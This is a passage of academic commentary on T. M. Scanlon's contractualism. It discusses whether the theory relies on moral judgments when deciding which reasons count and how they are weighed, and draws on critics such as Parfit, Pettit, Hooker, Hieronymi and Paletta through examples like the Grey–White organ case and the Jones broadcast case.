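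A contractualist might remove these words by saying that the racial principle is arbitrary. The woman has as much reason to want quiet as a man in the other group, and race has no bearing on how much anyone needs it. By contrast, a nurse who works nights and sleeps during the day could point to a relevant difference. None of this requires a moral judgment. But arbitrariness gives the woman an objection only if similar reasons deserve similar weight. Scanlon accepts that this requirement is moral and makes it a condition of the test as a whole. The woman can then object without calling the principle unfair, but only because the test already requires people to treat her reasons as equal to anyone else's.

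The life she would lead under the principle could also explain her objection. Suikkanen quotes Scanlon's instruction to consider what happens when people are "licensed and directed to think in the way that that principle requires". In the town with the racial principle, the woman lives among people who have learned to see her race as a reason for giving her the worst of things. They may think this way too when they hire staff, choose friends or decide whom to believe. Anyone has reason to avoid living like that, whether or not such treatment is wrong. This helps explain the objection to the coin toss, since members of both groups would have to live among people who had learned to sort them by race.

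It is less clear whether the woman may object to the lack of respect itself. In a footnote to the 2025 draft, Scanlon discusses the status people have when others regard parts of their lives as off limits. He counts this status as an attraction of living by contractualist principles and not as a reason for rejecting a principle. He doesn't apply the point to race. If he did, the woman would have to base her objection on the principle's arbitrariness and its effects on her life.

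If contractualists count disrespect as a ground for rejecting a principle, they also have to deal with people who want more respect than they should get. Suppose a society is giving up the custom of bowing, and an aristocrat who has been bowed to all his life feels humiliated when shopkeepers treat him like anyone else. If feeling humiliated gives people an objection, he has one too. A critic will say that the woman's complaint counts and his doesn't because she is entitled to equal respect and he is not entitled to deference, which is a moral judgment. The contractualist can instead allow the aristocrat's objection and reply that other people have a much stronger objection to spending their lives bowing to him. This keeps moral judgments out of the grounds, provided that people can compare the two objections without relying on a moral judgment.

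### Counting only well-being

Contractualists could avoid these difficulties by counting only losses of well-being. Everyone's objections would then be about things like pain, hunger or illness, which people have reason to avoid whatever their moral views. But this version of the theory permits principles that seem plainly unacceptable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that will survive as long as at least 90 per cent of people keep off it. Suppose one principle lets a privileged racial minority, a tenth of the population, walk on the grass while everyone else keeps off, and the alternative is a ban for everyone. The majority cannot walk on the grass under either principle, so the exemption does not make them worse off. The ban would stop the minority from walking on the grass without improving the lawn. If only the benefit of walking on the grass counts,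 the minority can reject the ban in favour of the exemption, but nobody can reject the exemption in favour of the ban.

If people could take turns, members of the majority could object that the exemption deprived them of an occasional walk. But they would surely still object if taking turns were impossible. A defender of the well-being version could say that the exemption hurts their feelings, but then their objection would disappear if they had become so used to their inferior position that it no longer hurt.

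Contractualists who admit fairness as a ground for rejecting a principle can easily explain why the majority may reject the exemption, but they then have to show that they haven't simply assumed that the exemption is wrong. Those who count only well-being can avoid this circularity more easily, but they find it harder to get the right verdicts.

Even the well-being version may rely on moral judgments. Darwall reports that Scanlon, in his 1975 essay "Preference and Urgency", worried that measuring well-being by people's preferences would let those with expensive tastes make heavy demands on everyone else. One person may lose as much happiness from going without fine wine as another does from going without heating. Scanlon therefore looked for an objective criterion to show which interests are "urgent". On Darwall's reading, an urgent interest is one that gives a person a strong claim on others.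 A contractualist who used this criterion to decide which losses of well-being count would be relying on a moral judgment, even without appealing to fairness.

The requirement that reasons be generic offers a possible solution, since few people need fine wine but nearly everyone needs heating. Suikkanen gives a practical reason for this requirement. Nobody knows in advance which people will occupy each position under a principle, so the only useful information is what people in general have reason to want.

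Counting reasons other than well-being also doesn't commit Scanlon to moral grounds, because some reasons are neither moral nor about well-being. If a man reads his neighbour's letters and she never finds out, she may be no worse off in any way she could notice. She still has reason to want control over who reads them, and she could want this without deciding whether reading them is wrong. Scanlon thinks people have reason to want privacy whether or not any convention provides it, although they need conventions to settle exactly what others may look at.

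Control over one's letters therefore still counts as a non-moral ground for rejecting a principle, as do pain, poverty, shame and the prospect of living among people who think less of one's race. Unfairness counts only when reduced to a complaint about arbitrariness, which has force because the test already requires equal treatment. "It is wrong" and "it is unjust" do not count as non-moral grounds.

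Whether even a non-moral reason counts may depend on a prior moral judgment. In the World Cup case, the viewers' enjoyment of the match is not a moral reason. But Scanlon points out in the 2025 draft that the television company should consider it when scheduling routine maintenance, and choose a time when few people are watching, because the company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted broadcast and may have taken their money. The same enjoyment doesn't count against interrupting the broadcast to free Jones from the electric shocks, however many people are watching.

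Scanlon concludes that whether an interest is relevant depends on the decision and on how the people involved are related, not just on how much is at stake for them. He calls this "broadly speaking a moral question". He thinks this does not make the theory circular as long as contractualism itself can answer the question. He believes it can in Jones's case, where the viewers' expectations are like a promise that someone may break to help a person in serious need. But he concedes that contractualism may not be able to answer such questions more generally. Where it cannot, people would need a moral belief from outside the theory to decide whether even something as ordinary as enjoying a football match could be grounds for an objection.

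## Whether comparing those reasons is a moral judgment

Even if people reject principles only on non-moral grounds, such as pain, someone still has to judge whose grounds are strong enough. Nagel, reviewing Scanlon's book in the *London Review of Books*, asked where people are to find the standards for justifying their conduct to one another, and whether Scanlon had only postponed the search by one step. Critics who call this weighing of reasons circular think people take the standards from the beliefs about right and wrong they already have.

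### What counts as a slight sacrifice

According to Suikkanen, *Moral Contractualism Comes of Age* (Hughes and de Wijze 2001) points out that the Rescue Principle needs standards for what counts as a "dire plight" and a "slight" sacrifice. People can set these standards only by comparing the reasons of those who need help with the reasons of those who would have to give it. *Contractualism, spare wheel, aggregation* (Hooker 2003) objects that people make this comparison using their moral intuitions about how far the duty to help extends, and that the contractualist test has not yet validated those intuitions.

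Suppose a driver on a remote road finds a hiker with a broken ankle. No ambulance can come for six hours, but if she takes him to hospital she will miss her sister's wedding. Hooker worries that her view of this sacrifice will depend on whether she already thinks she ought to take him.

Scanlon says we have no clear idea of a reason's weight apart from judgments about when it would be sufficient for a choice, so he does not think she could measure some hidden quantity instead. Even when the facts can be measured, as with hours of pain, he is inclined to agree with Parfit that the strength of the reason to relieve someone's pain may also depend on how badly off that person would otherwise be.

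Macleod (2001), in *Making Moral Judgements and Giving Reasons*, calls Scanlon's approach "weakly regulated" constructivism. Constructivists hold that the correct principles are those a suitable procedure of reasoning would produce. Rawls defined his procedure tightly by specifying what people behind the veil of ignorance know and how they choose, while Scanlon asks people only to think carefully about the reasons that seem to apply. According to Suikkanen, Macleod concludes that contractualism becomes another form of intuitionism. Intuitionists hold that there are several basic moral considerations and that people have to judge in each case which one prevails.

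Macleod illustrates the point with followers of Thomas Hobbes, who would say that some people, given their situation and preferences, could reasonably reject principles that Scanlon thinks no one could. Many people find this view repugnant, but Macleod finds it hard to say which contractualist standard the Hobbesian has violated. The Hobbesian and Scanlon seem to consider the same generic reasons but disagree about how strong they are.

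Scanlon can answer part of this, because his test requires people to give similar reasons similar weight. A Hobbesian who counts his own broken ankle for more than a stranger's is not applying the test. But missing a wedding is not similar to lying on a road with a broken ankle. If the Hobbesian thinks the wedding matters more, no matter who misses it, Scanlon has to say, without relying on the belief that the hiker is owed a lift, that the Hobbesian has misjudged the reasons.

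### Two kinds of intuition

Suikkanen replies that the critics confuse two kinds of intuition. Moral intuitions are convictions that certain acts are wrong, while what he calls "intuitions of practical reason" concern what people have reason to avoid in their own lives. Before the driver decides what she owes the hiker, she can answer how much anyone would want to avoid missing a sister's wedding and how much anyone would want to avoid lying injured for six hours. Suikkanen thinks contractualists treat these answers as more basic and use them to test moral intuitions, without knowing in advance that the two will agree.

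There is some evidence that the results of comparing objections don't always match people's existing moral beliefs. Scanlon discusses an argument by the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, who compared the objections of people in need with those of people who could help them, and concluded from this that there is an extremely demanding duty to give aid. Most people don't start out believing in such a duty. If comparing objections only repeated their moral beliefs, it should have led to the more modest duty they already accepted.

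Suikkanen grants that people will disagree about how strong an objection is, and that some will misreport their own judgments to get principles that suit them. He thinks others can correct them in two ways. One is to check their information. People who object to a demanding duty of aid often imagine having to interrupt their lives repeatedly to help strangers. But taxes, welfare services and fire departments provide a great deal of help without such interruptions. Suikkanen quotes a passage Scanlon cut from the 1998 book, in which Scanlon says that people often exaggerate the sacrifice involved in paying higher taxes.

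Another way to compare the reasons is to check whether people are consistent. Suikkanen uses Garrett Cullity's idea of an "underminer", a fact that stops something else from counting as a reason. In one example, someone is planning a party because it will be fun, and then an accident happens nearby. Suikkanen thinks the accident stops the fun from counting in favour of the party at all, rather than outweighing it. People who object to a principle can therefore be asked why their objection counts, and they have to accept the same answer when it helps somebody else. If the driver says that a duty to help may not disrupt important family occasions, she has to accept this when she is the one lying on the road.

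These checks would improve many judgments but not settle all of them. Two people could know exactly what six hours with a broken ankle is like, apply their standards to everyone including themselves, and still disagree about the driver. Their disagreement need not be moral, since people also disagree about whether a painful treatment is worth an extra year of life. But Suikkanen claims that people do not rely on their old moral intuitions when they compare objections, and his checks show only that they can avoid doing so. A well-informed and consistent person may still find an objection strong because of her moral upbringing.

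His party example adds to the problem. The fun presumably stops counting because people nearby are hurt or frightened, and celebrating would show them disrespect. This looks like a judgment about how the host should treat them. If people use such judgments to decide what counts as an objection, they rely on moral beliefs before they compare anything.

### A standard that varies with the circumstances

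The dilemma about weighing that Paletta describes depends on the standard people use to compare objections. Pettit thinks there must be a single moral standard. As Paletta reports his view, the principles that survive objections will all secure for the worst off a level of happiness high enough to end their complaints, and this makes the principles correct.

Paletta answers that there is no single standard because being reasonable means taking other people's interests into account, and different interests are at stake in different circumstances. It may be reasonable to reject a principle that lets a judge favour her family in court, but not one that lets her favour them at home. He also denies that Pettit has found an independent standard in the position of the worst off, because the worst off in this context are just those with the strongest objections. When Betrayed objects to Cheater's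 disloyalty, for example, it doesn't matter which of them has more money.

This answers Pettit well, but not Hooker, who does not need a single standard. Moral beliefs also vary with circumstances, and most people already believe that judges should be impartial in court and may be partial at home. To answer Hooker, Paletta would have to explain the difference without assuming what judges owe to litigants.

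He could probably do so. Anyone who may one day appear in court has reason to want a hearing that doesn't depend on being related to the judge, and the judge gives up little by being impartial at work. The judge's children have strong reason to want her special attention at home, while strangers have little reason to object to it. Anyone could recognize these reasons without a view about judicial duty. They support Paletta's verdict better than his general claim that standards of reasonableness vary does.

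### Promises and intuitionism

Macleod's comparison with intuitionism raises the question of what people are judging when no rule settles a case. W. D. Ross, the best-known intuitionist, held that keeping a promise and helping someone are both "prima facie" duties, which bind people unless a weightier moral consideration opposes them. When these duties conflict, people have to judge which is more pressing. Suppose the driver promised her sister she would give a speech at the wedding. On Ross's view, she has to compare her duty to her sister with her duty to the hiker.

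Scanlon would have her ask which exceptions a principle of promise-keeping should allow. If promises were binding whatever happened, the hiker could reasonably reject the principle. But if people could break a promise whenever doing so would benefit someone else slightly more, promises would be worthless, and anyone who wants to rely on them could reasonably reject that principle too. The right principle lies between these two, and to find it people have to consider how serious the need is and how far an exception for needs of that kind would weaken their ability to rely on each other's word.

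The driver still has to use her judgment, and Scanlon admits that the answer may not be clear. But she is judging what people have reason to want, not how strict her duties are. Scanlon expects critics to say that he is only restating what people normally think about promises, and he replies that he is explaining why they should think it. His explanation goes further than Ross's in one respect, because it shows why a slightly greater benefit to someone else is not enough to release her from her promise, without assuming that promises are especially strict.

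### Grey, White and the organ

Parfit's case of Grey and White is harder for Scanlon because most people are sure of the moral answer. If Grey gives White one of his organs, he will shorten his own life by a few years but extend White's by many. They think the donation would be admirable but that Grey is permitted to refuse.

Parfit thought Scanlon could not agree. In 1998 Scanlon held that people cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening them when every alternative would burden others much more. Parfit called this the Greater Burden Claim. White would lose many more years of life if Grey kept the organ than Grey would lose by giving it up, so White could apparently reject any principle that let Grey keep it. By the same reasoning, people would have to give up money, property, time and energy whenever someone else would benefit significantly more.

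Scanlon replies that Parfit considers only the effects of a single transfer and leaves out what it would be like to live under the principle. Everyone has reason to want secure possession of their organs. Everyone might also need someone else's organ one day, so each person has reasons both for and against the principle.

White's reason for wanting a claim on Grey's organ is also weaker than it looks. He wants the extra years of life, but the principle that gives him the claim requires people to give up an organ whenever someone else would gain more years from it. He can't count on having those years, because he might have to hand the organ over a year later to a third patient who would live even longer with it.

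Scanlon compares this with Immanuel Kant's example of a man who wants to borrow money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone knew that such promises were permissible, nobody would lend him anything. Kant calls this a contradiction. Scanlon thinks that it only weakens the man's reason for wanting false promises to be permissible, and that we still have to judge whether the remaining reason is sufficient. In White's case he thinks it is insufficient, "although this may be disputed".

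White could avoid most of this difficulty by proposing instead that people can claim an organ only from its original owner, so that a recipient keeps whatever he receives. White could then rely on his extra years much as he relies on his other organs. Everyone might still have to give up an organ to a stranger, and Scanlon can say that people have strong reason not to want to live with that possibility. But his answer would depend on whether this reason is stronger than the reason to want many more years of life. A critic may suspect that Scanlon gives secure possession just enough weight to reach the verdict he already accepts.

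### One person's choice and a rule for everyone

Scanlon acknowledges the suspicion that this comparison is really a moral judgment about "how much we owe one another". He looks for reassurance in the fact that each person might be either a donor or a recipient. This lets him ask the prudential question of whether a person thinking only of her own good would have sufficient reason to give up secure possession of her organs in return for a claim on other people's.

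The dispute between Grey and White raises the interpersonal question of whether wanting this claim is a sufficient reason for someone to reject a principle that lets other people keep their organs, given those people's reasons for wanting to keep them. If this question had to have the same answer as the question about a single person's life, we could answer it by thinking about a single life, and we would have some assurance that the answer was not a moral judgment.

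If people lack sufficient reason to make the trade for themselves, it seems to follow that they lack sufficient reason to impose it on others. But people who do have sufficient reason to make the trade may still lack sufficient reason to impose it. Suppose a woman is afraid of dying young and would gladly accept the trade, while her brother cares more about keeping his body intact and would refuse it. Both choices may be reasonable. If she rejects the principle that lets people keep their organs, she deprives her brother of an option he has sufficient reason to prefer.

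The interpersonal question therefore includes people's reason for wanting to make this choice themselves, which the prudential question leaves out. Similarly, someone may have good reason to buy an expensive insurance policy without having good enough reason to make everybody else buy it.

Scanlon concludes that the reassurance is gone, because a judgment about what is prudent for one person does not settle what someone may impose on everyone. But this does not prove that the interpersonal judgment is moral, since it may still be about whether certain reasons are sufficient. The brother's wish to choose for himself supports Scanlon here, because the brother would have reason to want this whatever he thought people owed each other. We still have to judge whether his reason is strong enough when it means that someone like White dies much sooner, which is a question nobody faces when choosing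 only for herself.

Another reason to doubt that the prudential question could have provided much reassurance is that people are not equally likely to be donors and recipients. A man born with failing kidneys has much to gain from a claim on other people's organs and less to lose than most, while a healthy woman from a long-lived family may be much more likely to give than to receive. They could give the same prudential answer if they ignored these facts about themselves, but then they would be choosing behind something like Rawls's veil of ignorance, whereas the people in Scanlon's theory know who they are.

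### When people face different harms

Now that Scanlon lets the number of people count, he needs further comparisons. Suppose a rescuer can save either four people, W, X, Y and Z, from one rock or three people, A, B and C, from another. W wants to reject a principle that permits saving the three. Her reason to be saved and A's "counterbalance" each other, so neither prevails. B and C also have reasons against her rejecting the principle. W cannot adopt X's and Y's reasons as her own, but X and Y will also be saved if she rejects the principle, so their reasons counterbalance B's and C's. Nothing then prevents W's reason from being sufficient for rejecting the principle.

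This matching works because everyone stands to lose the same thing. If one group faced death and the other paraplegia, matching would require deciding how many cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death. Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of such equivalences and leaves open whether they require moral judgments that contractualism does not supply.

The risks a person would accept in her own life do not always settle how to weigh harms to different people, as the case of the organs shows. If a woman would accept a one-in-five risk of death to avoid certain paraplegia, perhaps five cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death. But anyone who used her ratio to decide between different people would be inferring an interpersonal answer from a prudential one.

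### Which reasons are relevant

If many lesser reasons can counterbalance a weightier one, the case for rescuing Jones from the transmitter room is again in doubt. Scanlon no longer compares Jones's pain with the loss to just one viewer, so the viewers' combined losses might counterbalance it if the World Cup audience is large enough.

Scanlon prevents this by saying that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. He gives the example of a father deciding whether to stay at work and revise a paper. His wife would like help with a project, and his daughter wants him to listen to her music practice. Together these reasons may be enough for him to go home, even if neither would be enough alone. But they matter as they do because of his relationships with his wife and daughter.

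The television company's obligation to its viewers comes from the expectations it has created. Scanlon thinks that Jones's pain is clearly sufficient reason to disappoint them, and that the obligation therefore lapses. He agrees with the philosopher Victor Tadros that the viewers' reasons are disabled, not outweighed, which means they count for nothing however many viewers there are. If Jones's pain merely outweighed those reasons, the reasons of enough viewers might together outweigh his pain.

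A utilitarian will ask why Scanlon considers whether Jones's pain disables the viewers' reasons before adding those reasons up. Scanlon answers that people first have to know which of each other's reasons they owe it to each other to consider. He therefore calls the relevance of a reason a broadly moral question, though the exceptions to promise-keeping can settle it in the company's case.

He then imagines that the viewers are unrelated strangers who have been promised nothing. He thinks that if their enjoyment did not count even when the company had given them an assurance, it is unsurprising that it does not count without one. This is plausible, but there is now no obligation for Jones's pain to cancel, so Scanlon has to judge directly that people need not consider a stranger's momentary enjoyment when someone else is in great pain. He accepts that his theory explains less if relevance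 is a moral matter, but he still thinks this is the best way to understand such cases.

A contractualist might try to derive this judgment from the test itself. Suppose we propose a principle that lets people ignore strangers' small pleasures when someone is in great pain, and ask whether anyone could reasonably reject it. One viewer's objection to this principle is plainly weaker than Jones's objection to the alternative, but there are millions of viewers. To know whether their objections can be added together, we have to know whether they are relevant, which is what we were trying to find out. The charge of circular weighing is therefore harder to answer here than in the case of the driver, who could compare two burdens without first deciding what she owed the hiker.

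### When the verdict is clearer than the comparison

Scanlon sees a further problem, which is that these comparisons are often unclear even if none of them is moral. This does not matter when the moral question is unclear too, as when people wonder how much they must do to help others. But it seems clear that Grey may keep his organ, and much less clear whether people have stronger reason to want secure possession of their organs or to want a claim on other people's. Scanlon admits that this mismatch may cast doubt on his answer to the question of content.

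People can be less certain of an explanation than of what it explains. Astronomers were surer that Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit than that an unseen planet, later named Neptune, was pulling on it, but Neptune was the explanation. The difference in certainty is more awkward for Scanlon because he also wants to describe what people are thinking about when they ask what is right or wrong. If someone is certain about Grey but undecided about the comparison, it is hard to believe that her certainty comes from the comparison.

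Scanlon replies by asking what the alternative is. If Grey's right to his organ is simply a moral fact, it is unclear why White should accept it as a reason to go without. Perhaps people are only interpreting the standards their society already accepts, and hoping that everyone has reason to accept them because they value the protection those standards provide. On this view, Scanlon says, contractualism tries to fulfil that hope by revising what morality is about.

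He also allows people to reason in the other direction. When contractualism conflicts with their firm moral judgments, he says, they may change their minds about whether the reasons for rejecting a principle are sufficient. Someone who is sure of Grey's right could therefore conclude that people must have very strong reason to want secure possession of their organs. This need not be circular, though it seems to be what Hooker complained of. Astronomers inferred from the orbit of Uranus that Neptune existed, even though Neptune explained the orbit. In the same way, Grey's right could be evidence of how strong people's reasons are, while those reasons explain why he has the right.

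The astronomers who predicted Neptune could then look for it with a telescope. Contractualists also need a way to check how strong people's reasons are without relying on the moral verdict. They could ask what a person would choose for herself, but Scanlon has shown that her answer may not settle what she can impose on others.

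## What wrongness is and what makes acts wrong

Even if people can compare a baby's agony with a torturer's amusement without relying on any moral judgment, a critic can still say that the agony is enough to explain why the torture is wrong. Scanlon answers this charge in a note to the 1998 book, which Hieronymi discusses in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, by telling Thomson that his formula is "an account of what it is for an action to be wrong". On this account, the baby's needless suffering and death are what make the torture wrong, because they would make it reasonable to reject any principle that permits such torture.

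### Poison and torture

A non-moral example illustrates the distinction Scanlon relies on. For a substance to be poisonous is for it to be liable to kill or injure people who take it into their bodies. Cyanide is poisonous because it stops cells from using oxygen, whereas a death cap mushroom is poisonous because it destroys the liver. Cyanide's effect on cells makes it poisonous *by* making it liable to kill, so it would be odd to complain that "liable to kill" adds nothing because the effect already explains why cyanide is poisonous.

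Scanlon can agree with Thomson that torturing a baby is wrong because of what it does to the baby. He adds that the baby's suffering makes the torture wrong by giving people sufficient reason to reject any principle permitting it. A broken promise may be wrong for a different reason, such as that someone was relying on it. The two acts are alike in that principles no one could reasonably reject forbid them both.

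Scanlon therefore denies the first premise of the redundancy charge, and Philip Stratton-Lake denies it on his behalf. Scanlon doesn't offer rejectability as a feature that competes with the suffering to explain why the torture is wrong.

His wording can suggest otherwise. Everson (2007), in *A Unified Moral Terrain?*, points out that even a utilitarian could agree that an act is right if and only if people can justify it to others. The utilitarian thinks that people can justify the act because it is right, and that it is right because it produces the most happiness. Contractualists differ in claiming that acts are wrong *because* unrejectable principles forbid them, which sounds like the explanation critics find redundant. But "because" can introduce an explanation of what wrongness is or of what makes acts wrong. Similarly, a drink can be called poisonous because it would kill you or because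 it contains cyanide, and the two explanations don't compete.

The comparison between being wrong and being poisonous shows that Scanlon's position is coherent. But everyone agrees about what it is to be poisonous, whereas Thomson need not agree with Scanlon about what it is to be wrong. So Scanlon still needs a reason for thinking that suffering makes acts wrong only by making principles rejectable.

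### Two betrayals

Hieronymi argues that pain cannot fully explain why an act is wrong. Stamping on someone's foot for fun is wrong because it hurts, but a dentist also hurts people and usually does nothing wrong. Even calling an act unspeakably horrible doesn't imply that it is wrong, since emergency surgery can be horrible.

A critic might answer that *needless* pain is enough to make an act wrong. Hieronymi replies that some wrong acts cause no needless pain, and that we would still want to know what "needless" means. The torturer's fun requires the pain, so calling the pain needless seems to mean that his fun doesn't justify it.

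Paletta makes the same argument by comparing Cheater, who betrayed his best friend for pleasure, with someone who betrays a friend to prevent a terrorist attack. The disloyalty and the friend's pain are the same in both cases, but in the second, the people whom the attack would harm have a stronger objection to a principle forbidding the betrayal than the friend has to one permitting it. Only the first betrayal is wrong, so disloyalty and pain alone cannot determine whether a betrayal is wrong.

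The critic can reply that the whole set of reasons determines whether the betrayal is wrong. In the first case the friend's pain counts against the betrayal and only Cheater's pleasure counts for it, whereas in the second many lives count for it. Someone who knows all this seems able to explain both verdicts without asking what anyone could reject.

Paletta answers that a principle can survive the objections to it. To say that people could reasonably reject the principle is to make a further claim about the objections, that those on one side are more significant. This is true, but any theory that weighs reasons involves claims of this kind. An intuitionist such as Ross could say that the duty of loyalty gives way to the duty to save lives but not to the desire for pleasure, and a utilitarian could compare the total effects on everyone's welfare. Both would reach the right verdict about each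 betrayal. Paletta's cases therefore show only that wrongness depends on some comparison of reasons, which need not be Scanlon's.

A contractualist can make a better case with examples in which the reasons for and against a single act leave something out. Hieronymi quotes an example from Scanlon about people who live in a desert and are obligated to feed needy strangers who come to the door. Suppose a woman has plenty of bread tonight and a hungry stranger knocks. Feeding him will be very little trouble. But under a principle that requires her to feed strangers, she has to keep them in mind whenever she shops or plans a meal, which may be a real burden over the years. Hieronymi argues that effects like this can change our verdict about what someone has most reason to do.

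The critic can add the burden of all that shopping to the set of reasons. But he then has to explain why it bears on what the woman should do tonight, since she has already bought the bread and won't get her time back by sending the stranger away. The contractualist can easily explain this, because what she owes the stranger depends on which principles people could reject, and the shopping gives someone in her position a reason to prefer a less demanding principle. The test therefore helps determine which reasons belong in the set.

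A rule consequentialist could also count the shopping, as part of the total burden of having everyone follow the principle. So the example gives more support to judging acts by principles than to judging principles by what individuals could reject. It also does not help much with torture, where the suffering in the single act seems enough to explain why torture is wrong.

### Pettit's two readings

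In "Two Construals of Scanlon's Contractualism" (2000), Pettit asks what Scanlon could mean by identifying wrongness with unjustifiability. He takes Scanlon to hold that an act is right if and only if the agent can justify it to every other person, taken one by one, and that we can know this by reflection alone. By contrast, we know only from experience of tomatoes that something is red if and only if it is the colour of a ripe tomato, though that claim is a useful guide to which things are red. Pettit thinks there are two ways to understand Scanlon's stronger claim.

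Rightness may be like redness. People call things red because they look red to normal observers in normal conditions, but redness itself may be a physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light. Similarly, people may use the word "right" for acts they can justify to everyone, while some other property that right acts share makes them justifiable. Pettit calls this the semantic reading, because justifiability would then explain only how people use the word.

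Alternatively, rightness may be like being U. Fashionable Londoners changed what counted as U whenever the middle classes began to catch up, so being U was nothing more than having their approval. On this reading, which Pettit calls "semantic-cum-substantive", being right is nothing more than being justifiable to everyone.

Pettit leaves open which reading Scanlon intended, but he thinks contractualism needs the second to be the radical theory Scanlon wants, one that explains what rightness is and not just how people recognize it.

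He objects that the redness reading leads beyond contractualism. R. M. Hare held that what guides our use of "right" is whether we could prescribe an act universally, and then argued that the acts that pass this test are those that maximize happiness. If Scanlon's test is like this, we should also ask what the acts that pass it have in common, and the answer would be a deeper theory of rightness that need not be contractualist.

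Someone might reply that philosophers are content to leave the physical nature of redness to scientists, and that they can be equally incurious about rightness. Pettit answers that people see that a tomato looks red without thinking about anything else, so they can treat redness as whatever unknown property causes this experience. But to tell that an act is justifiable, people have to consider whether it is fair, kind, honest and so on. Right acts must therefore have in common some pattern in these values, and philosophers can look for it by reflection.

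Pettit's main objection to the U reading is that it leaves mysterious why some acts are justifiable and others are not. Suppose some pebbles pass through a sieve because they are 0.2 inches wide, and others because they are 0.3 inches wide. There must be a more general explanation, such as that every pebble that passes is less than 0.4 inches wide. On the U reading, Scanlon has to say that one act passes his test because it is kind and another because it is fair, but that no general pattern in these values explains why both pass. Pettit finds this very hard to believe.

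He also thinks the U reading misdescribes how people think. In his view, they ask whether an act is right in order to find out whether they can justify it, just as they think a picture pleases people because it is beautiful and not the other way round. This is less persuasive, because people sometimes learn a fact before they learn what explains it. Someone may read that a mushroom is poisonous and infer that it would make her ill, but to be poisonous is just to be liable to harm people like her.

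Poisons also suggest an answer to the argument about the sieve. Cyanide and death caps harm people in different ways, and there may be no chemical property that all poisons share and all harmless substances lack. Poisons are united by their effects on bodies. A contractualist can say that wrong acts are likewise united by their relation to people's reasons, even if the acts have little else in common.

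Whether this answer succeeds depends on whether people's objections have a common measure. If every objection were about a loss of happiness, we might be able to describe all wrong acts by a pattern in who loses how much. That pattern wouldn't depend on what people could reject, just as the width of the pebbles doesn't depend on the sieve. Pettit could then say that the pattern explains both why the acts are wrong and why people could reject principles permitting them. Scanlon denies that there is a common measure. Its absence would make objections hard to compare, but it would also give him some reason to doubt that wrong acts share any simpler pattern.

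Pettit is a consequentialist, and he rejects contractualism even on the redness reading because it conflicts with his intuitions about what is right. But he thinks Scanlon has identified something important, which Pettit calls civility. It is a code that people learn when they learn to give each other reasons without coercion or manipulation, and they resent others who break it. Pettit thinks an act can be uncivil without being wrong, or wrong without being uncivil. If so, Scanlon has explained what it is for an act to be uncivil, but not what it is for an act to be wrong.

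### Scanlon's retreat

In 1998, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, Scanlon held that "wrongness is the property of being unjustifiable". He withdrew this claim in his 2004 replies to critics, which Parfit quotes, writing that he "should have avoided describing contractualism as an account of the property of moral ..." and that he could drop the claim without affecting his other claims for the theory.

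One difficulty with the original claim is that people who reject contractualism also call acts wrong. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon observes that people disagree about what it is to be morally wrong, and that some think moral standards are God's commands. These people still seem to contradict a contractualist when they call an act wrong and the contractualist says it isn't. This suggests that both share a more general idea of wrongness. According to Hieronymi, Scanlon describes this idea, at its most minimal, as the idea that something "mustn't be done".

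In the 2004 replies, Scanlon distinguishes being wrong in the contractualist sense from being wrong in a general sense. The harm an act would cause may make it reasonable to reject any principle permitting the act, and so make the act wrong in the contractualist sense. Being wrong in this sense then makes it wrong in the general sense.

This changes his answer to Thomson. In 1998 he could say that the baby's suffering makes the torture wrong, and that the torture's wrongness consists in rejectability. If rejectability *makes* the torture wrong in a general sense, it is a wrong-making feature too, though one that depends on the suffering. The critic can then ask again why the suffering doesn't make the torture wrong directly. Scanlon may have been right that he could drop the property claim without affecting his other claims, but the property claim had let him deny the first premise of the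 charge of explanatory redundancy.

### Parfit's senses of "wrong"

Parfit welcomes the change because he thinks the original claim faces a dilemma. If "wrong" just means "forbidden by some principle no one could reasonably reject", Scanlon's formula amounts only to the claim that acts are wrong in this sense when they are wrong in this sense. Parfit calls this a "concealed tautology", which people could accept whatever their moral beliefs. If "wrong" means something else, the formula is informative, but wrongness no longer consists in being forbidden by such a principle.

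He proposes that when an unrejectable principle forbids an act, this makes the act wrong in three other senses: the agent cannot justify it to others, it is blameworthy, and it gives the agent reason for remorse and others reason for indignation. Being forbidden by such a principle is a different property from being blameworthy, so it could not be what blameworthiness *is*. But it might be one of the "highest level wrong-making properties", under which we can group others such as causing pain or breaking a promise.

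The part about blame needs a qualification because, as Hieronymi explains, on Scanlon's later view someone who accidentally stamps on another person's foot may do something impermissible without being blameworthy. An unrejectable principle forbids what he did, but this doesn't make him blameworthy if he has an excuse. Parfit could say that forbidden acts are blameworthy only when the agent has no excuse. Blameworthiness would then depend partly on what the agent was thinking, not only on which principles people could reject.

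The informative version also raises again the question of what makes acts wrong. If the torturer is blameworthy, the natural explanation is that he hurt a baby for fun. Parfit can accept this and add that hurting a baby falls under the higher-level property. Whether that property is redundant depends on whether it explains anything the lower-level features don't.

Higher-level explanations are often useful. A driver may lose her licence both because she drove at ninety miles an hour and because she drove dangerously. The danger is not redundant, because it explains why her speed counted against her on a public road when it would not have on an empty test track. It also explains what speeding has in common with driving drunk. Rejectability can likewise explain why a dentist may cause pain and a torturer may not, and what torture has in common with reading someone else's letters.

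Parfit thinks this unity gives Scanlon a strong reason to extend the theory to every wrong act. But even then, Scanlon would be claiming that acts are wrong "in part because" unrejectable principles forbid them, so the baby's pain could also make the torture wrong directly. Someone who thinks the pain is enough to make it wrong can keep that view even if a more general explanation also covers promises and letters.

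### What Scanlon still claims

In the 2025 draft, Scanlon still asks for an account of "what it is to be morally right or wrong". He says that facts about what people owe to each other are facts about which principles it would be reasonable to reject. This is close to the claim he withdrew, but it covers only what people owe to each other, not everything they call wrong.

Limiting the claim in this way exposes Scanlon to another version of Parfit's complaint, that he explains only whatever part of morality fits his theory. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon replies with what he calls the remorse test. He finds that people have different reasons to care about different kinds of moral fault, such as wronging someone and neglecting one's own talents. He concludes that these are separate subjects, and that he hasn't drawn the boundary between them to suit his theory.

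The limited claim also has a consequence that no tautology could have. Scanlon doubts that every question about whether reasons are sufficient has a definite answer. If some don't, he says, then some questions about what people owe to each other may lack definite answers too. Someone who thinks there is always a fact about whether an act wrongs another person would have to reject either his theory or his doubt about reasons.

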